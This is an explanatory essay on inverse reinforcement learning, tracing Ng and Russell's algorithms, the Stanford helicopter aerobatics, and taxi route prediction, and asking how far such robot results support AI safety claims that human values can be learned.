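# How AI Safety Writings Used Robotics Results in Inverse Reinforcement Learning as Evidence That Values Can Be Learned

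## What inverse reinforcement learning is, and what a robot result could show about human values

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring an agent's goals from a record of its behavior. The agent may be a person, an animal or a program. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, posed the problem in 1998. Over the next two decades, researchers credited IRL with aerobatic helicopter flight, robot navigation among pedestrians and the prediction of taxi routes. In the same period, some writers on AI safety came to think that a very capable machine would have to learn what people value, because nobody could write it all down. Some of them cited the robotics results as evidence that such learning was possible.

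Whether a program that learns from a helicopter pilot shows that a machine could learn what people value depends largely on what the program has learned. It can fly like the pilot without having identified the pilot's goals. It can also find goals that fit every recorded flight but still fail in new situations.

### The forward problem and its reverse

Researchers usually model an agent's situation as a Markov decision process. A state is a full description of the situation at one moment, such as a vehicle's position and speed. An action is something the agent can do in a state, and a transition rule gives the chance that each action leads to each next state. A policy says what the agent does in each state. A reward function scores each state or action, and the agent tries to maximise the total score over time. Later rewards usually count for less because a discount factor γ, between 0 and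 1, multiplies the reward once for every step of delay.

Planning means computing the best policy from the reward function and the transition rule. Reinforcement learning looks for the same policy by trial and error. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines IRL as finding the reward function that best explains an agent's policy or recordings of its behaviour, given every other part of the decision problem. Researchers call these recordings expert demonstrations, whoever produced them.

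Arora and Doshi illustrate the appeal of IRL with a car merging onto a busy motorway. A designer could write a reward by hand that gives +1 for an action that narrows the speed gap with the nearest car and −1 for one that widens it. But this reward leaves out the distance to keep from the cars in front and behind, and each added term requires more tuning. With IRL, the designer would instead estimate the trade-offs from recordings of people merging.

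In most methods, the designer still chooses the features, which are measurable quantities such as speed or distance to an obstacle. The program learns only a weight for each feature, and the reward is the weighted sum of the features.

### Russell's question and the first algorithms

Russell had several reasons for posing the problem, none of them about making AI safe. Scientists who model human or animal behaviour need a reward function but cannot observe one directly. A machine that learns a task from a demonstrator could infer the demonstrator's reward as an intermediate step. An onlooker may also know that people balance considerations such as speed and cost without knowing how much weight they give each. Arora and Doshi recount that Russell also argued that a reward transfers better than a policy, because a slight change in the environment can make a copied policy useless while leaving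 the reward as valid as before.

Andrew Ng and Russell gave the problem its first algorithms in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They began by describing every reward function under which a known policy is optimal. Let R be the list of rewards, one per state. Let P be the table of chances of moving from each state to each other state under the observed policy, and Pₐ the same table for an agent that takes action a everywhere. The value V of a state is the discounted total that the agent collects from there on, so it equals the state's own reward plus γ times the average value of the next state:

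V = R + γPV, which gives V = (I − γP)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix.

The observed policy is optimal exactly when no other action leads, on average, to a more valuable next state:

(P − Pₐ)(I − γP)⁻¹R ≥ 0, in every state and for every action a.

A computer can solve these inequalities easily because they are linear in R, but too many rewards satisfy them. If R is zero everywhere, the left side is zero and the condition holds for any policy, because an agent that gains nothing from any action has no reason to prefer one. Many less trivial rewards usually satisfy the condition too. Ng and Russell called this degeneracy. The usual term now is unidentifiability, which means that many different reward functions explain the same behaviour equally well.

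They dealt with it by a rule of thumb. Among the rewards that pass, and within a fixed limit on their size, the algorithm picks the one that makes the observed action beat the next-best action by the widest margin, summed over all states. A penalty on the size of the rewards pushes most of them to zero. This yields one answer, but the mathematics does not establish that the agent's real reward is the one with the widest margin.

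Ng and Russell also gave an algorithm for the more realistic case in which the learner sees only sample runs of the policy. They tested their algorithms without a robot, on simple problems with either finite or continuous sets of states. In one problem, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* shows, all the reward was in a single state. Even so, they called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

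### Four rooms and a door

A small example shows how much behaviour can leave undetermined about a reward. Four rooms stand in a row. At each step a walker may move one room left, move one room right or stay, and collects the reward of the current room, with a discount factor of 0.9. Reward A gives 5 in room 3 and 10 in room 4. Reward B gives 5 in room 1 and 10 in room 4. Under both, staying in room 4 forever gives a total discounted reward of 10 + 9 + 8.1 + …, or 100.

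| | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 | Room 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward A | 0 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Best value under A, no door | 77.0 | 85.5 | 95 | 100 |
| Best value under A, locked door between 3 and 4 | 40.5 | 45 | 50 | 100 |
| Reward B | 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Best value under B, no door | 77.9 | 81 | 90 | 100 |
| Best value under B, locked door between 3 and 4 | 50 | 45 | 40.5 | 100 |

With no door, the values rise from left to right under both rewards, so the best policy under either is to go right to room 4 and stay there. An observer who sees the walker follow this policy can't tell which of the two rewards it has, no matter how many walks they watch.

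Now suppose there is a locked door between rooms 3 and 4. From room 2, a walker with reward A goes right to room 3, while a walker with reward B goes left to room 1. If a robot inferred A from a person whose real reward was B, it would go from room 2 to room 3 and stay there. Room 3 is worth nothing to that person, and a total of 45 was available to the left.

Ng and Russell's rule of thumb does not solve the robot's problem. Suppose a third candidate, C, gives a reward of 10 in room 4 and zero elsewhere. The margins between the best and next-best moves add up to 37.1 under C, 32.1 under B and about 28.1 under A (counting moves with the same effect as one), and C also has the smallest rewards. The rule therefore selects C from these three. But when the door is locked, C gives the robot no basis for choosing a move, because every room it can reach has a reward of zero.

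Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make the same point with a maze whose walls the experimenter can move. They set aside one kind of ambiguity as harmless, because doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to each, changes no choice in any environment. The ambiguity that matters is the kind in the corridor, where two rewards lead to the same choices in one environment but different choices in another. In their simulations on 10-by-10 grids, with a top reward of 10, the best estimate from any single maze still had an error of more than 5.

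Their remedy is to watch the same agent in several environments. If an experimenter could choose any transition rule, the number of environments needed would grow only with the logarithm of the number of states. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) report in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that recent work has shown that as few as two environments can be enough if they differ sufficiently. These results are an advance on the position in 2000, but they require an expert who follows a known decision rule, and changing a person's circumstances is much harder than changing a maze.

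Imperfect experts can help distinguish reward A from reward B. Many later methods assume a demonstrator who makes random mistakes, more often when a mistake loses little reward. Such a walker would linger in room 1 more under B than under A. But *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that watching this type of expert in one fixed environment still can't reveal two things: bonuses that later losses exactly cancel, and any change to the reward in situations the expert never reaches.

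### The argument from robots to values

Value learning is the proposal that an AI system should learn what people value instead of having programmers specify it. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) described the problem in a technical report, announced in MIRI's *New report* (2015), on ways to build a system that learns what to value.

IRL was an obvious candidate for the job. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that it "may offer a viable approach". The robots come in through a further step, the proof-of-concept argument, which goes from "IRL worked on this robot" to "human values can be learned from behaviour". Spelled out, it needs something like these premises:

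1. IRL found out what a skilled person wanted, in a task where writing the goal down by hand was too hard.
2. What a person values in life is also a reward function, larger than a pilot's goal in flight but the same kind of thing.
3. People's behaviour depends on their values in the way that the method assumes.
4. Getting from one task to a whole life takes more data, more features and better algorithms, but no new idea.

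In a passage on aligning AI with human values through IRL, *The Concept of Criticality in AI Safety* (2022) acknowledges that the approach has "certain weaknesses", then adds that agents trained this way can learn reward functions for complex tasks. The only evidence it gives is a citation to a paper by Pieter Abbeel and Ng. But in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), Abbeel and Ng claimed that their program would perform nearly as well as the expert "even though we may never recover the expert's reward function". Such performance is useful for getting a task done, but it does not establish that the program learned what the expert wanted.

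The idea that values are a reward function has critics too. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) objects that a reward function reduces values to a single scale. The reward function records that a person ranks one outcome above another but not why, and one often needs the reason to judge an unfamiliar case.

People make mistakes, so their behaviour does not always reflect their values. A method that treats those mistakes as deliberate choices will infer the wrong values. Researchers use the term "misspecification" for a wrong assumption about how behaviour depends on reward.

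The choice of features looks like the weakest point in the claim that only scale is missing. Engineers can list the quantities that matter in flying or driving, but nobody has such a list for a human life, and a program cannot learn the weight of a consideration that its features leave out. Arora and Doshi count sensitivity to the designer's choice of features among the main challenges of IRL, even for ordinary tasks.

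Robot results still support the more modest argument that, for some tasks, behaviour is a better source for a usable reward than a designer's guesswork. How much more a given result supports depends on what the researchers measured.

### Four things a robotics result may show

A robotics result here means a published success of a robot, simulator or route predictor that is credited to IRL. It may show any of the following:

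- Matching: the program did the task about as well as the expert, in the setting of the demonstrations.
- Prediction: the program forecast behaviour that it had not seen.
- Recovery: the program found the reward function that the expert really had, apart from harmless changes of scale.
- Transfer: the learned reward led to behaviour that the expert would rate highly in a new situation.

Apprenticeship learning aims to perform a task about as well as a demonstrator, whether or not the program recovers the demonstrator's true reward. Abbeel and Ng's method shows why recovering it is optional. A policy's feature expectations are the average discounted totals of each feature over time. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the policy's value is the same weighted sum of its feature expectations. So if the program's feature expectations equal the expert's, the program gets as much reward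 as the expert under every possible set of weights, including the true one. This guarantee depends on the features covering everything the expert cares about.

Researchers can fairly test the program's forecasts by comparing them with recordings they held back. This is a poor test of motives, though, because in the corridor without a door, rewards A, B and C all predict every future walk perfectly.

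Recovery is hard to test. Comparing two reward functions number by number is misleading, because rescaling a reward function changes its numbers but not the behaviour it produces. Arora and Doshi favour a measure called inverse learning error, which is the difference between how much true reward the expert's policy earns and how much the learned policy earns. Calculating it requires knowing the true reward. A researcher who programmed the expert knows it, but nobody knows the true reward of a human pilot or driver, so even a very good flight or drive cannot establish recovery this way.

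Transfer matters most for value learning, since the machines that safety writers had in mind would act in situations that no human has demonstrated. *What is ambitious value learning?* points out that much work on IRL aims at imitation, which can at best equal human performance. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) similarly describes earlier work, including papers on the helicopter and on route prediction, as aiming to mimic good behaviour in the environments at hand rather than to generalise to new tasks.

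A single successful transfer does not prove recovery either. If the locked door were between rooms 1 and 2 instead, a walker in room 2, 3 or 4 would head for room 4 under both A and B, and a walker in room 1 could only stay there. The robot that wrongly inferred A would pass this test, but it would still walk the wrong way if the door between rooms 3 and 4 were locked.

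## The helicopter experiments, 2004 to 2010

Writers later credited inverse reinforcement learning for helicopter flights by Andrew Ng's group at Stanford University. They usually also credited the group's algorithm, which Pieter Abbeel and Ng published in 2004, but it contributed less to the flights than this suggests. When the group began flying aerobatics, it replaced the reward weights that the algorithm produced with hand-chosen ones. Its later and better flights depended mainly on learning a flight path.

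### Early flights with a hand-written reward

The group's first flights used a reward written by hand rather than IRL. Ng, Kim and colleagues (2003), in *Autonomous helicopter flight via Reinforcement Learning*, taught a Yamaha R-50, a helicopter 3.6 metres long, to hover. They recorded a human pilot for several minutes and used 339 seconds of the data to fit a model of how the helicopter responds to its controls. Their reward penalised squared errors in position and heading, squared velocity and large control inputs, and they set the weights to make the terms roughly the same size. A search program then tuned a small neural network until the simulated helicopter scored well. This network kept the real helicopter in the air on its first flight and hovered it more stably than a pilot trained and licensed by Yamaha.

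Competition manoeuvres needed a different reward from hovering. A helicopter that chases a moving target point always lags slightly behind it, so the hovering reward would have penalised even a very accurate flight and encouraged the helicopter to take risks to catch up. Ng and colleagues therefore penalised distance from the path instead of from the moving point, and added a bonus for progress along the path. With that reward, the helicopter flew three manoeuvres from the hardest class of a radio-control competition fairly accurately. *Inverted Autonomous Helicopter Flight Via Reinforcement Learning* (2004) reports sustained upside-down hovering achieved by the same method of learning a model from flight data and then using reinforcement learning.

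### Matching an expert without knowing the reward

Rewriting a reward until the robot behaves is slow, and Abbeel and Ng thought this kept reinforcement learning out of many applications. They gave the example of motorway driving, which they could both do, though they did not believe they could write down how a good driver trades off speed, following distance and choice of lane. In a footnote, they suggested that a driver is perhaps really maximising "personal happiness", and that the practical problem is to express happiness in terms of things a program can observe.

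So they started quite close to the question of human values, but their method goes around it by matching the expert's feature expectations, the average discounted totals of the features. Write φ(s) for the features of state s, each between 0 and 1, and w for the expert's true weights, so that the reward is w·φ(s). A policy π with feature expectations μ(π) then has the value w·μ(π). If μ_E stands for the expert's feature expectations,

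|w·μ(π) − w·μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε.

The left side is the gap in value between the program and the expert. The double bars denote length, so ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ is the straight-line distance between the two sets of totals. The first step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which holds for any two lists of numbers. The second step holds if the weights, ignoring their signs, add up to at most 1 and the distance is at most ε.

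In a simple driving example, two features, "in the right lane" and "clear road ahead", are each worth 1 or 0 at every step. With a discount factor of 0.9, each feature's total can be at most 10. The expert's totals are 7 and 8 and the program's are 6.9 and 8.1, a distance of 0.14. If the true weights are 0.25 and 0.75, the expert scores 7.75 and the program 7.80. If they are 0.8 and −0.2, because this driver likes to follow other cars, the expert scores 4.0 and the program 3.9. No permitted weights can make the scores differ by more than 0.14, so it isn't necessary to know which weights are right.

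To get the totals to match, Abbeel and Ng use a loop:

1. Start with any policy and work out its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. If the margin is ε or less, stop.
4. Otherwise use ordinary reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection and go back to step 2.

Suppose that the road allows the driver only three policies:

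| Policy | Right lane | Clear road |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stay in the right lane behind a lorry | 10 | 0 |
| Stay in the left lane | 0 | 10 |
| Overtake the lorry and return (the expert) | 7 | 8 |

The program happens to start with the policy of staying behind the lorry. The weights that most favour the expert over this policy are about −0.35 for the right lane and 0.94 for a clear road. The best policy under those weights is to stay in the left lane for good, which the expert never does. In the second round, the weights must favour the expert over both policies. They are 0.71 each, and the best policy under them is to overtake and return. This policy's totals equal the expert's, so the loop ends.

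The driver's real weights may be quite different, because overtaking and returning is the best policy for anyone who likes the right lane and values a clear road between 0.375 and 3.5 times as much. On another road, one option might total 9 for the right lane and 2 for a clear road, and the other 5 for each. Equal weights favour the first option, but a driver who cares three times as much about a clear road would take the second.

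Abbeel and Ng warned that the learned reward need not be the real one, and the online post *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* also highlights this warning. The loop ends with a collection of policies. The designer either inspects them and picks one, or has the program choose one by weighted random selection at the start of each run. Such a mixture can match the expert's averages even if no single run looks like anything the expert would do.

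They also proved that the loop ends after a limited number of rounds, and worked out how many recordings are enough. With k features and an accepted chance of failure δ, it suffices to have

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

recorded runs. For the two-feature driver, a tolerance of 1 and a 5% chance of failure, this comes to about 1,750 drives. That is a worst-case figure, and their own tests needed far fewer. If the true reward also depends on something that the features leave out, the program's shortfall grows at most in proportion to the largest error that the omission causes in any state. The result is reassuring about small omissions. It gives little comfort if the missing consideration matters a lot.

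### Tests on a grid and a simulated motorway

Abbeel and Ng tested the method only in simulation. The first test used a grid of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 square regions. Each region had a one in ten chance of carrying a reward, and moves failed 30% of the time. Because Abbeel and Ng had set the reward, they could measure the program's score as a share of the expert's. With only a few recorded runs of the expert, the program scored nearly as well. A program that repeated the expert's actions needed far more runs, since it moved at random in any cell the expert had not visited in those runs. Two others, which copied the expert's usual actions in each region, never matched the expert, however many runs they had.

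This is good evidence that a learned reward can make better use of a small amount of data than imitation can. The test measures performance, though. The true weights were known, but the paper does not report how close the learned weights came to them.

In the second test, one author drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, some deliberately bad. The car travelled at a fixed 25 metres per second, faster than all the other traffic, so it sometimes had to leave the road to avoid a crash. Five of the 15 features recorded the car's lane (counting the verges as lanes), and the other ten recorded the distance to the nearest car in that lane. The program ran for 30 rounds on each style, and the researchers then chose a policy by inspection.

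| Style | Driver's time in collision | Program's time in collision | Learned weight on collisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nice: avoid cars, prefer the right lane | 0% | 0.01% | −0.077 |
| Nasty: hit as many cars as possible | 11.7% | 13.3% | 0.234 |
| Right lane, swerving off the road to avoid cars | 0% | 0% | −0.106 |
| Right verge, returning to the road to hit cars | 6.0% | 5.7% | 0.108 |
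| Middle lane, ignoring all other cars | 6.0% | 5.4% | 0.009 |

The program appeared, by eye, to imitate every driving style. Most of the learned weights also make sense. Collisions have a negative weight for the careful drivers, a positive one for the vicious drivers and one near zero for the driver who ignores traffic. Other weights are harder to interpret. The fourth driver spent 71% of the time on the right verge, yet the verge's weight was slightly lower than the right lane's. The distance features presumably made up the difference. Abbeel and Ng noted that their theory gives no guarantee about the weights, and that they could not score the result against a true reward because they had never specified one.

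The five styles also show that the method works whether or not the expert's goals are good, since it reproduced the driver who aimed at other cars as readily as the one who avoided them.

### Flips, rolls and funnels

*An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight* (Abbeel, Coates and colleagues, 2006) reported the first autonomous performance of four manoeuvres on a real radio-controlled helicopter: a flip, a roll and two kinds of funnel. In a flip the helicopter turns end over end, and in a roll it turns over sideways. It is meant to stay in place during both. In a funnel it flies sideways around a circle, with either its tail or its nose towards the centre, pitched so steeply that its body sweeps out the shape of a funnel.

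The team first used a pilot's flying to build a model of the helicopter. For the flips and rolls, the pilot spent five minutes on frequency sweeps, moving each of the four controls back and forth at varying speeds to show how the helicopter responded. The team then used linear regression to fit equations that predict acceleration from the current motion and control inputs. The sensors worked badly upside down, so all the data came from upright flight. The model still worked for flips because the forces on a helicopter, apart from gravity, do not depend on its orientation when measured along axes fixed to its body. For the funnels, the team added recordings of the pilot flying them. The first controllers performed less well on funnels, and the team went through two more rounds of flying and refitting the model.

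The team used differential dynamic programming to turn the model and a reward into a controller. A computer can quickly find an exact solution to a control problem with linear equations and squared penalties. A helicopter's equations are not linear, so the method replaces them with linear ones that hold near the current path, solves the easier problem, and repeats this around the new path. At first this failed for the flips and rolls because no real helicopter could fly the target path. The team got around this by starting with an imaginary helicopter that follows its target automatically and gradually changing it into the real one.

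The helicopter flew twelve circuits of a tail-in funnel with a radius of 5 metres at a speed of 5.3 metres per second. Its typical (root-mean-square) error was 1.5 metres in position and 15 degrees in heading. Expert pilots can fly that accurately for one or two circuits at most.

### How the team chose the reward

The 2006 reward had 24 features: squared errors in the helicopter's position and motion, squared control inputs, squared changes in those inputs between time steps, and squared errors accumulated over time. The weights on these features determined how the controller traded them off. The team recorded a pilot's flight and ran the 2004 algorithm on it. They wrote that the weights it produced along the way were "often unsafe to fly on the helicopter", so they "hand-chose" weights instead, raising or lowering the ones for features on which the helicopter differed most from the pilot.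 They described this as following the philosophy of the IRL algorithm but not its strict formulation.

The two-feature driver shows how such weights can arise. Its first-round weights made the car move into the left lane and stay there, because they were only required to favour the expert over one bad policy. The 2004 guarantee covers the collection of policies at the end of the loop, and earlier policies can be very different from the expert's. Such policies do no harm on a simulated motorway, but they may crash a real helicopter.

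*Apprenticeship Learning For Helicopter Control* (2009), a later account by the group, describes the manual procedure in more detail. If the controller consistently used larger control inputs than the pilot but held its position better, the team would increase the penalty on inputs and reduce the penalty on position errors. They reached a good reward in a few trials. The algorithm would adjust the weights in the same direction, because it also responds to differences between the controller and the pilot. But in the manual procedure, a person decided which weight to change and by how much, and could refuse to fly anything that looked dangerous.

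The pilot contributed even less to the reward for the flip. Abbeel and colleagues spent about an hour choosing the weights in the cost matrices by hand, until the simulated helicopter could flip indefinitely. The real helicopter then oscillated, which it had not done in the pilot's flips, so the team increased the penalty on rapid changes in the controls. This gave them their final controller. They reused the flip's cost matrices for the rolls.

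In the flip, a demonstration's only contribution to the reward was one correction to weights that the engineers had already written. The correction was useful, and the idea behind it came from IRL, but no program worked out the pilot's goals. A reader who turned straight to the paper's conclusion could easily miss this, because the conclusion credits apprenticeship learning algorithms with determining the reward function and does not repeat that people chose the weights.

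### Learning the path that the pilot meant to fly

In its 2010 journal paper, the group rated its flips and rolls from 2006 as "novice-level", though it rated the funnels of the same period as expert-level. The trouble was partly the target path, which the engineers had written by hand. The path had the helicopter turning over without moving from the spot, which is impossible, so there was always a large error, and the weights determined which part of it was tolerated.

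In *Learning for Control from Multiple Demonstrations*, Coates, Abbeel and Ng (2008) derived the helicopter's target path from a pilot's demonstrations. They used several flights because even an expert drifts sideways during a flip, and a helicopter that followed a single recording would repeat the drift. A pilot tends to make different mistakes each time, so several flights together may reveal the path the pilot intended. Simply averaging the flights fails, partly because the pilot flies some stretches faster on one attempt than on another, and partly because the average of several flyable paths may be impossible to fly.

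Their method treats the intended path as hidden and each recorded flight as a noisy view of it. In simplified form:

- z(t+1) = f(z(t)) + β(t) + noise
- y(j) = z(τ(j)) + δ(j) + noise

Here z(t) is the intended state of the helicopter and its controls at time t, and f is a rough model of how the helicopter flies. The correction β(t) accounts for the model's consistent errors at that point in the manoeuvre. The second line describes moment j of a recorded flight, which corresponds to moment τ(j) of the intended path, and δ(j) is how far the pilot has drifted by then.

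The path, the timing and the amount of noise are all unknown, so the algorithm alternates between two steps. It estimates the path from a guess at the timing, using a Kalman smoother, a standard tool for following a changing quantity through noisy measurements, and updates its estimate of the noise. It then uses a technique from speech recognition to find the timing that best aligns each recording with that path, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. The aligned recordings also show how the helicopter behaves at each point of the manoeuvre. In the first 40 seconds of one routine, the rough model's error in vertical acceleration was one to two times the acceleration due to gravity.

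The team could also build their own knowledge of a manoeuvre into the program. They told it that the helicopter should stay in place during flips, rolls and the "tic-toc", in which the helicopter points its tail towards the ground and swings back and forth like an upside-down pendulum. For their "airshow", a routine of many manoeuvres in quick succession, they told it that loops should lie in a vertical plane.

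The results were much better than those of 2006. The spread in position during rolls fell from about 4.6 metres to about 2.3. Hand-written paths for the tic-toc had failed repeatedly, but the helicopter flew the learned path at the first attempt. It also completed the airshow, with a typical position error of 3.29 metres on its first run and 1.75 metres after the team improved the model with data from the helicopter's own flights. By 2010 the group could teach the helicopter a new manoeuvre in under an hour. According to Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010), in *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning*, the pilot would fly about ten demonstrations, and the team would keep the five or so that were reasonably good.

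The reward in these flights penalised departures from the learned path, from the controls that went with it and from the expected changes in those controls. *Apprenticeship Learning For Helicopter Control* explains that the team had chosen the weights earlier, with the manual procedure used for the flips and rolls. The weights also mattered less now, and a wide range of them worked, probably because the helicopter could fly the learned path almost exactly and had few errors left to trade off. The group found that it was often enough to scale the features to about the same size. Ng and colleagues had used the same rule of thumb for hovering in 2003, in work that did not use IRL.

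### Whether a learned path is a learned goal

One can fairly call this learning a reward. Abbeel and colleagues classified the method that way in 2010, and a penalty for leaving a path is a reward function whose main content, the path, came from the pilot. Of the Stanford results, this one comes closest to finding out what somebody wanted, because the method separated what the pilot meant to do from what the pilot did. Matching feature expectations does not attempt that. The loops in the learned path were rounder and more consistent than the pilot's own, though nobody had specified that loops should be round. The pilot agreed that the helicopter flew better than the demonstrations.

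However, the program inferred what the pilot wanted only in a narrow sense. The 2008 paper distinguishes its method from IRL, which extracts a reward function "rather than a trajectory" from demonstrations. A trajectory does not show why the pilot would fly it, or what the pilot would do if a tree stood in the way. The program also assumed that every demonstration was an attempt at the same manoeuvre, with errors of a few known kinds. This is reasonable for a professional who has agreed to fly ten loops. Some of the intention also came from the engineers, who specified in advance that the helicopter should stay in place during flips.

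For emergency landings, the team deliberately departed from the pilot's example. In these landings, called autorotations, the engine no longer drives the rotor, so the pilot uses the descent to keep it spinning and then uses its stored energy to land softly. Abbeel and colleagues divided the landing into three phases. For the glide, they set target speeds typical of the pilot's own. For the flare, which slows the helicopter near the ground, they used a slowed-down version of the pilot's best demonstration. They did this because the pilot could judge height more accurately than the helicopter's instruments could measure it, while the instruments measured rotor speed more accurately, so the safest landing for the pilot was not the safest for the autopilot. The helicopter made 25 such landings without damage. Imitating the pilot more closely would probably have been less safe, and recognizing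 this required people who understood both the pilot and the machine.

In the 2010 paper, the helicopter performs the "chaos", which many pilots consider the hardest aerobatic manoeuvre. It flips repeatedly in place while spinning about its vertical axis, typically at more than 300 degrees per second. For this manoeuvre, the pilot demonstrated only in-place flips, not the chaos itself. At first glance, this looks like the transfer that value learning needs, from a demonstrated task to a new and harder one.

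The engineers themselves worked out how to get from ordinary flips to flips with a fast spin. Their usual controller failed at such a high spin rate, so they rewrote the problem to control only the tilt of the rotor disc, regardless of where the nose pointed. They removed the spin from both the model and the reward, corrected the controls for the helicopter's turn between commands, and set the spin rate themselves at 320 degrees per second. With the target rate set to zero, the same controller flew ordinary flips, with the tail drifting slowly round.

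## Driving, route prediction and other robot results, 2006 to 2016

While the Stanford group was flying helicopters, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University were studying how people choose a path across a landscape or a city. Their best-documented result is a program that predicts taxi drivers' routes. Other groups later adapted its mathematics for robots that move among pedestrians and for robot arms.

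### Planning a path like the teacher's

An outdoor robot often plans its path on a cost map, a grid that gives each cell a penalty for crossing it. Engineers usually set the penalties by hand and adjust them after watching the robot. In *Maximum Margin Planning*, Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) had a program work out the penalties from a teacher's example paths.

The program looks for feature weights under which the teacher's path beats every other path, and by a wider margin the more the other path differs. If y* is the teacher's path, f(y) lists the feature totals of path y and w is the list of weights, the condition is

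w·f(y*) ≥ w·f(y) + L(y), for every path y,

where L(y) is, in the simplest version, the number of cells that y visits and the teacher's path does not. Often no weights satisfy all of these conditions, so the program may break some of them at a penalty.

In one test, the features came from a single satellite image. The researchers sorted its colours into five classes and added blurred copies to show what lay nearby. After one example path along a road, the planner kept to roads in a different part of the map, and after an example through the trees, it kept to the trees. A second test used measurements of height, reflectance, colour and shape from a laser scan of the ground. In areas held back from training, the planned paths often matched the teacher's. Where they didn't, they still tended to follow roads and avoid buildings and grass.

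Two alternatives did much worse. One was a classifier that predicted the teacher's next step correctly 70% to 85% of the time, but errors add up over a long path. At 85% accuracy, with independent errors, it would get ten steps in a row right only about a fifth of the time. The other learned costs from regions that a trainer had labelled as low-cost or high-cost, and it planned poorly even though the trainer had already seen the successful cost maps.

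This is good evidence that people can show a robot where to go more easily than they can rate the terrain numerically, but it is not evidence about what the teacher valued, and Ratliff and colleagues did not claim it was. They described IRL as a separate line of work that tries to extract the agent's reward. They designed their own method only to mimic the teacher's output, and called it "agnostic about a real underlying MDP [Markov decision process] or reward function".

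### A probability for every route

Maximum margin planning runs into difficulty when no reward makes the recorded behaviour clearly the best. This is common with people, who are inconsistent and who respond to things that the features leave out. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore gave every possible route a probability, which rises exponentially with its reward:

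P(route) = exp(θ·f) / Z.

Here f lists the route's feature totals, θ lists their weights, and Z is the sum of exp(θ·f) over all routes, so the probabilities add up to 1. Two routes with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra point of reward makes a route about 2.7 times as likely.

Suppose three routes lead from a station to an airport, and the program starts by guessing a penalty of 0.5 for each mile and 1 for each hard left turn.

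| Route | Miles | Hard left turns | Reward under the first guess | Predicted share | Drivers' actual share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 6 | 1 | −4 | 66.5% | 70% |
| B | 8 | 1 | −5 | 24.5% | 10% |
| C | 6 | 3 | −6 | 9.0% | 20% |

Under this guess, the predicted average trip has about 6.5 miles and 1.2 hard left turns. The drivers actually average 6.2 miles and 1.4 turns. The program predicts too many miles and too few left turns, so it raises the cost of a mile and lowers the cost of a turn. It repeats this until the averages agree, which happens when the costs are about 0.97 per mile and 0.63 per turn. The predicted shares are then 70%, 10% and 20%, the same as the drivers'.

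But perhaps the drivers avoid route B because it crosses a toll bridge. The features don't include tolls, so the program attributes the toll's effect to distance. It still predicts choices among these three routes perfectly, but in a city without tolls it would overestimate how much drivers avoid long routes.

The exponential formula comes from the principle of maximum entropy, which is to choose the probabilities that satisfy the known constraints and otherwise assume as little as possible. The constraint, taken from Abbeel and Ng's 2004 method, is that the program's average feature totals must equal the demonstrator's. Many sets of probabilities can meet this constraint, and some are absurd. In *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, a companion paper on the same taxi drivers, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) imagine a driver who covers 136.3 miles of interstate highway and crosses 12 bridges in a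 month. A model could match those totals by avoiding highways and bridges on every trip but one, and driving in circles for 136 miles on that trip. The maximum entropy rule excludes this by spreading the highway miles over many trips.

The rule also compares whole routes instead of single turns. In an example from the 2008 paper, three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first stretch of road. A model that picks each turn separately gives those two routes a probability of 25% each and the other route 50%. For the trip from B to A the percentages change, although the roads are the same. The maximum entropy model gives each route a probability of one third in both directions.

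A city has too many routes to list, so the program adds up the exponentials road by road, working backwards from the destination. It then works forwards from the starting point to calculate the expected use of each road. The formula is exact when each action has only one possible outcome, as a turn on a road map does. When outcomes depend on chance, the researchers used an approximation that assumes chance has little effect on behaviour.

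The problem of unidentifiability remains, and Ziebart and colleagues called recovering a person's exact reward weights "an ill-posed problem". Their method does determine which probabilities to assign to routes, and it keeps the performance guarantee of the 2004 method.

### Twenty-five taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

The data came from 25 Yellow Cab drivers, whose GPS recorders logged more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours of driving over about three months. The researchers matched the recordings to a map with more than 300,000 road segments and cut them into about 13,000 trips, treating a long enough stop as the end of a trip. They discarded roughly 30% of the trips as too short, too circular or too noisy. They trained the program on a fifth of the rest and kept 7,403 for testing.

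The 22 features were the miles on each type of road, in each speed category and on roads with each number of lanes, and the number of turns of each kind, from straight on to hard left. The program also learned a fixed penalty of 1.4 seconds per road segment, which discouraged routes made of many short roads. The weights were assumed to be the same for every destination.

For each test trip, the program received the starting point and the destination and had to predict the route between them.

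| Method | Distance shared with the real route | Trips with at least 90% of the distance shared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fastest route by estimated travel time | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Turn-by-turn probabilities | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Cheapest route under the turn-by-turn weights | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The maximum entropy model was the best on both measures, and the differences were statistically significant but modest. Predicting the fastest route, without learning anything from the drivers, got 72.4% of the distance right. What the model learned about turns, lanes and types of road added 6.4 percentage points. On almost half of the trips, its predicted route still differed from the driver's by more than a tenth of the distance.

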